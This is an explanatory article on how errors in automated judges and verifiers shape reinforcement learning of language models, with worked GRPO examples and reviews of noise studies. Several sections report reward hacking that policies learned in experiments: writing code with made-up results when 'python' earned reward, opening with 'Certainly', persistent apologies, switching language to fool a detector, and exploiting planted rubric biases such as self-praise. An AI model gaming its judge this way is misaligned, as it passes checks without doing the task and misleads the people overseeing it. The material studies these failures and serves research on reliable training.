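# Designing AI overseers whose errors cancel rather than compound

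## When a judge's errors cancel and when they do not

Large language models learn partly by writing answers to a question and having a judge score them, after which a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The judge can be a person, but training needs so many scores that developers increasingly use programs and other AI models instead. These automated judges make mistakes. Some mistakes average out over thousands of scores and do little more than slow training. Others repeatedly skew scores in the same direction, and the model learns the mistake.

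Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" because, for any question, it assigns a probability to every possible output. The judge is whatever scores the outputs. A judge that checks them against a reference answer or a set of tests is also called a verifier. The score is the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject".

### One group of four outputs

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a training method that now underlies most openly published reasoning models, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide one round of it into four steps. The policy writes several outputs to the same question. The judge gives each a reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which yields the output's advantage:

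$$A = \frac{r - m}{d},$$

where r is the output's own reward, m the group's average and d its standard deviation.

Finally it adjusts the policy so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, whose answer is 408, and the policy writes four outputs, two of them correct. The last three columns give the advantages under a judge that makes no mistakes, one that wrongly accepts C, and one that wrongly rejects B.

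| Output | Answer | No mistake | Accepts C | Rejects B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 408 | +1 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| B | 408 | +1 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| C | 398 | −1 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| D | 418 | −1 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

If the judge accepts C, training makes that wrong answer more likely instead of less likely, and A and B lose almost half the advantage they should have received. If it rejects B, training makes that right answer less likely. If it accepts all four outputs, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. The worst case occurs on a question the policy cannot yet answer. If all four outputs are wrong and the judge accepts one, that output gets an advantage of +1.73, the largest possible in a group of four.

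### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

A judge makes a false positive error when it accepts a wrong output, and a false negative error when it rejects a correct one. Both are common. An incomplete set of tests may pass a broken program, and a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2".

For training, though, the direction of an error matters less than what it depends on. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. For example, a judge that flips one in five of its verdicts, chosen at random, makes random errors. An error is systematic if it depends on some other property of the question or the output, such as its format or a keyword. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, adds a narrower category, exploitable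 errors, which are systematic false positives whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it.

Many systematic errors are not exploitable. One audit that Gupta and Joshi cite found a mathematics checker that accepts any answer off by one when the correct answer is 10,000 or more. A policy has to solve nearly all of the problem to get that close to such a large number, so it gains little from the error. In a less contrived case, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. Training did not make those wrong programs more common in any family, and in one their share drifted downwards.

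Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow training down, provided the judge accepts right outputs at a higher rate than wrong ones (a positive value of Youden's index, J). Exploitable errors can stall training or ruin the policy, sometimes even when they are very rare at the start.

### Three conditions for cancelling

A judge's errors cancel over a long training run if they are not biased in any direction, are independent from one judgment to the next, and cannot be predicted from the output being judged. Real judges often violate more than one of these conditions at once, but each violation does a different kind of damage.

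A judge's bias does harm when it favours one kind of output over another. A judge that adds 0.2 to the reward of every output in a group changes nothing in GRPO, which subtracts the group average. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through an example of harmful bias with human raters. The raters compare pairs of outputs, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices and then serves as the judge. If each rater's errors are independent and centred on zero, more labels dilute them. But suppose stressful working conditions affect a fifth of the labels and, in those labels, raise the chance of choosing the more emotionally validating answer by 15 percentage points. The overall preference for that answer then moves from 50% to 53%, and collecting a million more labels would make the 53% estimate more precise without bringing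 it back towards 50%.

Training can also amplify the shift. In their model, the shift gives the favoured answer a reward advantage of about 0.12, and training multiplies that answer's odds by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple. The stressed raters are a hypothesis and the numbers are illustrative, but the same calculation applies to any shared bias.

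If a judge's error is drawn at random each time it scores an output, an output overrated today is as likely to be underrated tomorrow, and the two updates roughly cancel. A fixed error pushes the policy in the same direction every time. Egashira and colleagues came close to testing this with a verifier that accepted any output containing the word "python", right or wrong. When the rule always applied, the policy learned to write code-like text with arbitrary answers, and its accuracy fell to near zero. When the rule applied 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy no longer exploited the rule, and training was close to normal. The experiment does not isolate the effect of redrawing the error, because applying the rule half the time also halves the average bonus. A wrong answer with the keyword then earns 0.5 on average while a right answer always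 earns 1, which probably explains much of the result.

A judge's error that is attached to one exact text, with no pattern behind it, has little effect on training, because a language model seldom writes the same long text twice. An error attached to a recognisable feature can spread, because an update to one output also affects outputs with similar features. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) derives this for a simplified policy, where the update to any output includes a contribution from every other output, in proportion to how similar their features are. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives a practical example in a case study of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy came to apologise persistently, and training collapsed.

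### Why a fixed reward model can pass for a noisy one

A reward model normally gives the same output the same score, with the same error, every time. A developer who tests the model on a thousand outputs may still see errors that look like noise, with an average near zero, because some outputs are scored too high and others too low. The test shows how large the errors are on typical outputs, but training searches for outputs with high scores, and a score can be high because the output is good or because the model overrates it. Once training has found an overrated output, scoring it again will not correct the error.

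In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model with a low enough average error on test data guarantees a policy close to the best available. But for any fixed level of test error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model achieves that error and the policy trained on it still does badly. This happens mainly because training moves the policy away from the outputs on which the developer measured the error. They also show that similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

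Shang and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite result, that wrong rewards have a negligible effect when they fall on outputs the policy rarely writes at the start. The results are compatible because the starting probability that counts as "rare enough" in their theorem shrinks exponentially as training goes on. A short run may never reach the overrated outputs, but the theorem does not rule out that a long run will. The theorem also covers only a simplified policy answering a single question.

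Average accuracy can mislead in a second way, because a test set mixes questions while GRPO compares outputs within one question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four candidate answers of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that gives all four the same top score may still match true quality well across a whole dataset, because it can tell easy questions from hard ones. Using that judge to choose among the four amounts to picking at random, with an expected quality of about 0.74. In GRPO, the tie would make every advantage zero.

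### Selection turns noise into bias

Even errors that meet all three conditions stop cancelling when someone keeps only the highest-scoring output. If a judge scores sixteen outputs of exactly equal quality with independent, normally distributed noise that has a mean of zero, the top score will on average be about 1.77 standard deviations above that output's true quality. With four outputs, the figure is 1.03. No individual score is biased, but choosing the highest one favors outputs whose errors raised their scores, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

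If the outputs do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected overstatement for K candidates as

$$(1-h^2)\,\sqrt{s^2+e^2}\;\kappa_K, \qquad h^2=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2},$$

where s is the spread in true quality, e the spread of the noise, and κ the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (the 1.77 and 1.03 above). With sixteen candidates and s and e both equal to 1, the winner's score stands about 2.5 above the average, and half of that lead is error.

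This affects GRPO less than it affects a one-off choice. An output that gets a lucky score in one round is reinforced more than it should be, but in later rounds other outputs get the lucky scores. A system that chooses once and builds on the result has no later rounds to offset the error. If the candidates are equally good, overrating the winner only makes the records inaccurate, since any other pick would have been just as good. The damage is greater when most candidates are worse than what they would replace. A change that lowers quality by one standard deviation of the noise will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the noise raises its score by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so the log records a gain of about half a standard deviation for a change that did harm.

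Hu and Tang observed the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test questions. The system reused the same questions in every round, so an instruction that happened to suit them kept that advantage in later rounds. The final score exceeded accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the bias on average, though a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

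Fresh questions help here because an answer key decides which answers are right. The bias can survive when the fresh score comes from another fallible model. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could raise employment above the level from random placement. A standard method, which predicts employment with a statistical model and then chooses the assignment with the highest predicted employment, still gave estimated gains of around 60%. In a separate theoretical analysis, they show that large false gains can arise even if the predictive model is accurate, stable and calibrated, and even if the assignment is chosen using one half of the data and evaluated by a second model trained on the other half. Both models can err in the same direction on the assignments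 that the optimisation favours.

### The early argument over human raters

The distinction between noise and bias was central to an older dispute about AI safety. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human raters err in regular, predictable ways. A system that learns to predict their ratings perfectly therefore learns their errors too, and a system that maximises those ratings will favour the cases in which people are fooled. Dario Amodei and colleagues had described a small example in 2017, when a simulated robot hand trained on human judgments learned to look as if it were grasping a ball by hovering between the ball and the camera.

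Sceptics could argue that biased human ratings should only slightly reduce performance, since neural networks can tolerate large amounts of bad data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11 labels in 101 were then right, against 10 by pure chance, yet the best network still reached 91% accuracy. The wrong labels were spread across the digits, so their effects roughly cancelled and the small excess of correct labels could still guide training. Noisier data did require more correct labels. Reaching 90% accuracy took 2,000 of them with ten random labels for each, and 10,000 with fifty. The result also held when the wrong labels were skewed towards particular digits, as long as the correct label stayed the most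 common by a small margin.

Part of the answer is the experiment's design. Rolnick and colleagues let the label noise depend on which digit an image showed but not on the image itself, and they explicitly assumed that no adversary was choosing the labels. Their networks also did not influence which images they were trained on. A policy, by contrast, produces the outputs that the judge scores, so training can steer it towards the judge's errors.

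That leaves open how far a policy will go to please a rater in practice. Defenders of training on human feedback replied that a language model starts out writing much like people do, and that a penalty for departing from this keeps it away from the strangest ways of pleasing a rater. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues had tested different strengths of that penalty in 2020, on a model trained to summarise text. As they relaxed it, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell.

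## Judges that err at random

Random errors are the easiest kind to analyse. Rad and colleagues showed that under GRPO, their effect on training depends almost entirely on J, the share of right outputs a judge accepts minus the share of wrong outputs it accepts.

### From J to the direction of training

Suppose a judge accepts a share a of right outputs and a share b of wrong ones, whatever the question and however the policy words its answer. If a share c of the policy's outputs to some question are right, the average reward in a large group is m = ac + b(1 − c). Rewards are either 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is d = √(m(1 − m)). A right output earns a on average, which gives it an average advantage of (a − m)/d. A wrong output's average advantage is (b − m)/d. Subtracting one from the other removes m:

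$$\text{gap} = \frac{a-b}{d} = \frac{J}{d}.$$

If a judge accepts 80% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, then J = 0.5. On a question the policy gets right half the time, the average reward is 0.55 and d is just under 0.5, so the gap is about 1. On the same question, a perfect judge has J = 1 and d = 0.5, so the gap is 2. The errors halve the learning signal, but it still favors right outputs over wrong ones.

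To get from the gap to a change in the policy, Rad and colleagues start with a policy that has only two options, right and wrong, and a single internal score that sets the odds between them. Each update moves the score in proportion to c(1 − c) times the gap, because a group whose outputs are all of one kind offers nothing to compare. Moving the score then changes the probability c by another factor of c(1 − c). With η for the learning rate, this gives

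$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{d}\,c^2(1-c)^2.$$

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides what happens. If J is positive, accuracy climbs towards 100%. If J is zero, accuracy only drifts with the luck of sampling, and if J is negative, it falls towards zero. (A policy that never writes a right output learns nothing from any judge, since c is then zero.)

Rad and colleagues summarise this as noise changing the rate of learning but not its outcome, and estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. That estimate is about right near the midpoint but too low later. Solving the equation for the judge in the example shows that the policy needs about 2.3 times as many steps as under a perfect judge to go from 50% to 90%, and about 4.6 times as many to go from 50% to 99%. False negatives cause the slowdown to grow. When nearly all outputs are right, a perfect judge's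 rewards hardly vary, so d is tiny and a rare wrong output gets a very large negative advantage. If the judge rejects a fifth of the right outputs, d stays large and the wrong output gets a much smaller negative advantage.

### The test on code

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, using 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program through its tests and then flipped verdicts at random to produce chosen error rates. Training used groups of eight outputs and lasted 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems at the first attempt.

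| Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J throughout. The collapse at J = −0.1 is steeper than such a small negative value would suggest, possibly because the training software gave zero reward to outputs over the length limit, which may have lowered the real J as outputs grew longer. The runs with positive J improved throughout, but none of the noisy ones caught up with the clean run in the time available. The experiment therefore supports the claim about how fast models learn better than the claim about where they end up.

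The two settings with J = 0.3 differ only in the direction of their errors, and false positives do more harm. Rad and colleagues connect this to how quickly the last errors disappear late in training, but that calculation implies that a judge with no false negatives should do better, the reverse of what they observed. The formula for the gap explains the result better. At 12.8% accuracy, the judge that makes only false positives accepts about 74% of all outputs, so a reward of 1 carries little information, and the gap is about 0.68. The judge that makes only false negatives accepts about 4% of outputs, all of them correct, and the gap is about 1.56.

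Those figures are for very large groups. In a group of eight, the stricter judge rejects everything about 73% of the time, and the policy then learns nothing from the question. Allowing for this, the gaps are about 0.75 and 0.60, still in favour of the stricter judge. The order reverses once the policy is right more than half the time, because the lenient judge then rejects only a few outputs, all of them wrong, and those rejections provide most of the information. At equal J, false positives should therefore do more harm on hard questions, and false negatives more harm on questions the policy has nearly mastered. The experiments here support only the prediction about hard questions.

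### Flipping whole questions and single outputs

In mathematics, policies seem to tolerate much higher error rates. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that uses a second network to estimate advantages. They reversed the rewards for every output to a randomly chosen share of the questions. With 40% of questions reversed, J is only 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%. The peak with correct rewards was 75.85%. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

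The climb from 5% overstates what the model learned. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model scored 41.6% before training, so some of Lv and colleagues' gain probably came from the model learning to present its answers in the form their checker expected. Lv and colleagues also tried rewarding stock phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking the answer at all. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of room to answer. They interpret their results to mean that training mostly brought out skills the model already had, which would take a weaker signal than teaching new ones.

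If so, noise tolerance should depend on the model, and it does. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that reasons less well, collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions. J is 0.4 at that rate, so the equation, which has no term for what the model knew beforehand, predicts only slower learning.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that reversing the verdicts on all of a question's outputs harmed training less than reversing verdicts on single outputs. They trained two models with GRPO on 374 short Python problems and scored them by the share of tests passed on 90 others. With 10% of groups reversed, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.891, against 0.900 without noise, and GLM4 9B reached 0.900, against 0.905. With 10% of single outputs reversed, their best scores were 0.864 and 0.866 respectively.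 Lv and colleagues had expected single reversals to do little more than slow training. The difference appeared in both models, but its size is uncertain because the single-output settings had only one or two runs each.

A likely explanation is that flipping every reward in a group changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2p, which equals J. A group of sixteen correct outputs is unaffected, because all sixteen get the same reward as each other whether or not the judge errs.

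A judge that errs independently on each output, at a 10% rate, will wrongly reject at least one output in about four in five groups of sixteen correct outputs. If it rejects exactly one, that output's advantage is −3.87, which pushes the policy strongly away from a correct answer. These pushes average out over time, but they make up a growing share of the updates as the policy improves and fewer groups contain a real mistake.

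Plesner and colleagues also raised the share of reversed groups. Qwen3 8B's best score fell by about 2 points at 30%, 8 points at 40% and 30 points at 50%. Even at 50%, the trained model ended above the untrained model's 0.487 on average, probably because the noise did not affect the judge's separate penalty for outputs with no code block.

### When delay becomes loss

Developers eventually stop training, so a delay can lower the final score. Suppose training lasts just long enough for a policy to go from 50% to 99% on some question under a perfect judge. Under the judge with J = 0.5 from the first example, Rad and colleagues' equation gives about 94% after the same number of steps. More training would close most of that difference.

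More training does not help if the developer also penalises distance from the starting model (a KL penalty). The penalty pulls harder the further the policy moves, while the push from the reward is proportional to J. Training settles where the two balance. If accuracy starts at c₀ and β is the strength of the penalty, that point satisfies

$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c}-\ln\frac{c_0}{1-c_0}=\frac{\eta}{\beta}\,\frac{J}{d}\,c(1-c).$$

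If the policy starts at 50% accuracy and η/β is set to 10 for illustration, a perfect judge raises the policy's accuracy to about 93%, and the judge with J = 0.5 raises it to about 83%. When J is negative, the same penalty keeps the policy's accuracy from falling all the way to zero.

Gupta and Joshi use this to explain an otherwise awkward result. El Mansouri and colleagues trained models with random reward flips for a fixed number of passes through the data, under a KL penalty. Losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points across models. The training also omitted clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points, so some of the loss may come from the training setup.

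### Wrong answer keys that match the model's own mistakes

In all the experiments so far, the wrong verdicts were picked at random. Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that verifiers don't usually fail this way. A wrong entry in an answer key produces the same wrong verdict every time the question comes up.

Zhu and Kang built a training set with this property by replacing the correct answers with wrong ones that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had itself produced. Shao and colleagues had already assembled such a set and found that training on it worked almost as well as training on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked the supposedly wrong answers and found that many were right, because either the original key listed only one of several valid answers or the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form. They removed 16.4% of the set,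 leaving 12,769 problems.

When the same model was trained on what remained, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct answers, and it lost a similar amount on two sets of competition problems. Averaged across the benchmarks, the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%. When Zhu and Kang gave the model several attempts at each problem, its success rate was up to 6.1 points lower than before training. With 50% wrong answers, none of five modified training algorithms consistently improved the results, including one that corrects for known error rates and was given the true rates.

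When a question's answer key is wrong, the judge rejects every right output and accepts the wrong outputs that match the key. If 40% of the policy's wrong outputs match the key, J is −0.4 on that question, and it stays negative on every later pass. Averaging over the dataset hides this. If a tenth of the questions have wrong keys and the judge is perfect on the rest, the average J is 0.86, which looks safe.

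Lv and colleagues' reversed questions also had a negative J while the reversal lasted. But every wrong answer to a reversed question earns the same reward, and the affected questions are chosen at random, so different questions don't push the model in a common direction. The model also rarely saw the same question twice, since its accuracy levelled off within 150 steps, and at 128 questions a step it would have seen fewer than 20,000 of the 57,000 problems by then.

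A model's own mistakes are less scattered, since one misconception can produce wrong answers to many questions. The model also already tends to give these answers, so it easily earns reward for them. Zhu and Kang's model earned 149% more reward on the wrong answer keys than on the correct ones, and its outputs became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

Gupta and Joshi also attribute the apparent conflict between the two studies to the kind of error. The losses were similar. Zhu and Kang's model lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500 with half the answers wrong, and Lv and colleagues' lost 3.8 points with 40% of questions reversed. The difference is in whether longer training can recover the loss. In theory it makes up for random errors, although Lv and colleagues' curves had flattened just short of the clean score. With a wrong answer key, longer training teaches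 the wrong answer more thoroughly, and Zhu and Kang saw no further gains after three passes.

Human mistakes in answer keys can do similar damage. Zhu and Kang found that 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, needed correcting. Five models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. None of these errors gave the policy a trick that works on every question, as a judge with a trigger word does, which may be why accuracy declined gradually instead of collapsing.

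### Gains from purely random rewards

Rewards from a judge with J = 0 carry no information about which answers are correct, but training on them can still raise a model's accuracy. When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, regardless of its answers, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse. The effect was also smaller on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition whose questions were newer than any of the models. There, rewards other than the correct ones changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

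Part of the gain seems to come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing Python code more often in its reasoning. Before training, it included code in 65% of its answers, though it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90%, and accuracy rose with it. Prompting the model to write code also raised its accuracy.

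A random reward can strengthen a habit because of clipping, according to the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards*. GRPO typically stops raising a word's probability within an update once it reaches about 1.2 times its earlier value. A word with a probability of 90% can never reach that limit, which would be 108%, but a word at 1% reaches it at 1.2%. When a word happens to be rewarded, its probability can therefore rise freely if the word is common but only slightly if it is rare, and over many updates the policy drifts towards what it already does most. Rad and colleagues' equation leaves this out because clipping has almost no effect when updates are small.

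*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, correct rewards steadily improved accuracy, while random rewards left it roughly unchanged or improved it slightly and erratically.

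Memorisation does not explain all the gains. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards improved both of its model families on tasks they already handled well, and argues that this existing ability matters more than contamination alone. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also found gains outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the strength of the model. By Gupta and Joshi's account, it calculates that the clipping effect is too small to act as a learning signal. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so they do not settle what causes the gains.

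Random signals can also do harm. When Zhu and Kang filled the answer key with random whole numbers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. J is close to zero for that judge too, because a random number almost never matches an output, right or wrong. At J = 0, the outcome depends on details that are not in the equation.

This affects how much to trust the other noise experiments, since 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. A run with J = 0 is a useful control because any improvement in it can't come from the judge's ability to tell right from wrong. That run gained 0.6 points in Rad and colleagues' code experiment and failed in Lv and colleagues', so random-reward gains do not explain the improvements they saw at positive J. Zhu and Kang's control was instead a reward for putting the answer in the required format, and their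 model did no better with entirely wrong answer keys than with this format reward.

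## Judges whose errors the policy can trigger

Rad and colleagues' equation treats a judge's error rates as fixed. If a judge instead errs whenever an output contains a certain word, its error rate depends on how often the policy writes that word, which training can change. Egashira and colleagues planted errors of this kind in an otherwise perfect verifier and tracked what the policy learned.

### Four outcomes on one arithmetic task

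The policies had to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the experimenters could compare the reward each output received with the correct reward. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a close variant of GRPO, using four outputs per question and new questions at every step. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier.

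The table gives each model's pass@1 after training, which is its accuracy on new questions with a single attempt at each.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
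| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the ideal level. In a plateau, it rises but stops well below that level, and in a collapse, it falls.

Training with the verifier that accepted near-misses plateaued because, by about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer the policy wrote. Nearly every group then received four equal rewards, so learning stopped. "Certainly" had a similar effect. The policy learned to open with the word and then do the sum much as before, usually correctly. Given 16 attempts at each question, this Qwen model answered 90.0% of the questions correctly at least once, compared with 91.0% after training with the perfect verifier. It could still do the sums, but it had missed the training that would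 have made it reliable.

The "python" trigger taught the same model to write code with made-up results, and the model then solved only 4.0% of questions in 16 attempts. This failure can't be predicted from J, because a verifier whose only errors are false positives still accepts every correct output, so its J cannot fall below zero.

### Conditional advantage and starting frequency

Both words earned the same reward, so the difference must lie in the outputs that contain them. Egashira and colleagues measure it by scoring each output with a perfect verifier, computing its advantage, and averaging over the outputs that contain the trigger t. They call the result the trigger's conditional advantage:

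$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y),$$

where S is the set of sampled outputs containing t, and A* is an output's advantage under the perfect verifier. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are right more often than other outputs to the same questions.

Suppose the policy writes four outputs for a question and only the first is right. A perfect verifier gives the first an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If the trigger appears only in the fourth output, the trigger's conditional advantage is −0.58. The faulty verifier accepts that output too, so the first and fourth both get an advantage of +1, and training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right one. If the trigger appears only in the first output, its conditional advantage is +1.73, and the faulty verifier makes no mistake on this group.

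To test the idea, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger, and they describe four of the runs in detail. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's outputs before this training.

| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Starting frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
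| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

These differences in conditional advantage are smaller than they look. If a share c of all outputs is right and a share g of those with the trigger, then in a large sample

$$C=\frac{g-c}{\sqrt{c(1-c)}}.$$

If c is 20% on every question, a conditional advantage of 0.27 means 31% of the outputs with the trigger are right, and one of −0.13 means 15% are. On these figures, that gap separates a plateau at 68% from a collapse to 2%. The phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt, which the policy learned to repeat instead of answering.

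Frequent triggers tended to cause collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a positive advantage also led to a plateau, because they spread along with the correct answers they tended to accompany. Rare triggers with a negative advantage faded, and training went almost normally. Egashira and colleagues attribute the fading to the true reward not reinforcing such triggers, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since the faulty verifier rewards them every time they appear. Perhaps correct solutions spread faster and displaced the kinds of output that used to contain these triggers.

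Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as the product of conditional advantage and starting frequency. The four examples do not fit this well. The product is −0.017 for "reason step by" and −0.008 for "let me verify", so the worst and best outcomes are adjacent when ranked by product. The two numbers predict more when kept separate. Gupta and Joshi also say that a "python" trigger that works only half the time is harmless because its conditional advantage is low, but the perfect verifier defines conditional advantage, so it does not depend on how often the trigger works.

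The outcome also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty verifier behaved like a perfect one. But it did worse than the other models when the verifier accepted near-misses, and collapsed at all but the tightest tolerance. Egashira and colleagues suspect that it could already produce nearly correct answers, so the verifier gave it little training signal for improvement.

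### Near-misses on one side of the answer

The near-miss verifier accepted wrong answers both above and below the right one. When Egashira and colleagues limited it to one side, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, yet the policy ended up less accurate. The effect was largest for OLMo3-7B.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and the policy's answers scatter by up to 5 on either side of a central value. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, a policy centred on 100 always earns the reward, so training doesn't push it away from 100. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, a policy centred on 100 earns the reward about half the time and one centred on 105 earns it every time, so training favours overestimates. An audit of error rates before training would have rated the second verifier as better because it accepts fewer wrong answers, even though it is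 the worse one to train against.

### Why false negatives mostly delay learning

When a verifier's only errors are false negatives, a wrong answer never earns a reward. The policy can increase its reward only by giving right answers and avoiding whatever makes the verifier reject them. The policies trained with the verifier that rejected a common formula mark first stopped using the mark and then learned the arithmetic.

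Egashira and colleagues also tested an extreme version that rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant rejecting nearly all correct answers. Both policies still learned to add, but each also picked up an unwanted habit that got its answers accepted. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese, and its accuracy then rose, though later than usual. OLMo3-7B kept writing in English but added repetitive words that confused the language detector.

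Random false negatives can hurt a policy more than systematic ones, because the policy can avoid only the systematic ones. OLMo3-7B ended at about 80% when the verifier rejected half of its right answers at random, compared with 93.0% when it rejected right answers with the formula mark. Avoiding a systematic error can still hurt performance, and the same model reached only 84.6% when the verifier rejected right answers *without* the mark. If a verifier rejects every answer on some topic, the policy can't avoid the error by changing its wording, and it learns nothing about that topic.

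### How quickly policies find a planted bias

For the many tasks with no exact answer, the judge is often a language model that grades outputs against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave such a judge known biases. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded the output, and a second copy added a bonus of 0.5 if the output had a chosen feature. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on either VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, or HealthBench, a set of health questions.

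They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the bonus was clearly inflating the reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring outputs. From the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, they also computed an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the feature in a successful output divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A value above 1 means the feature tends to accompany successful outputs.

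| Tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | A fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
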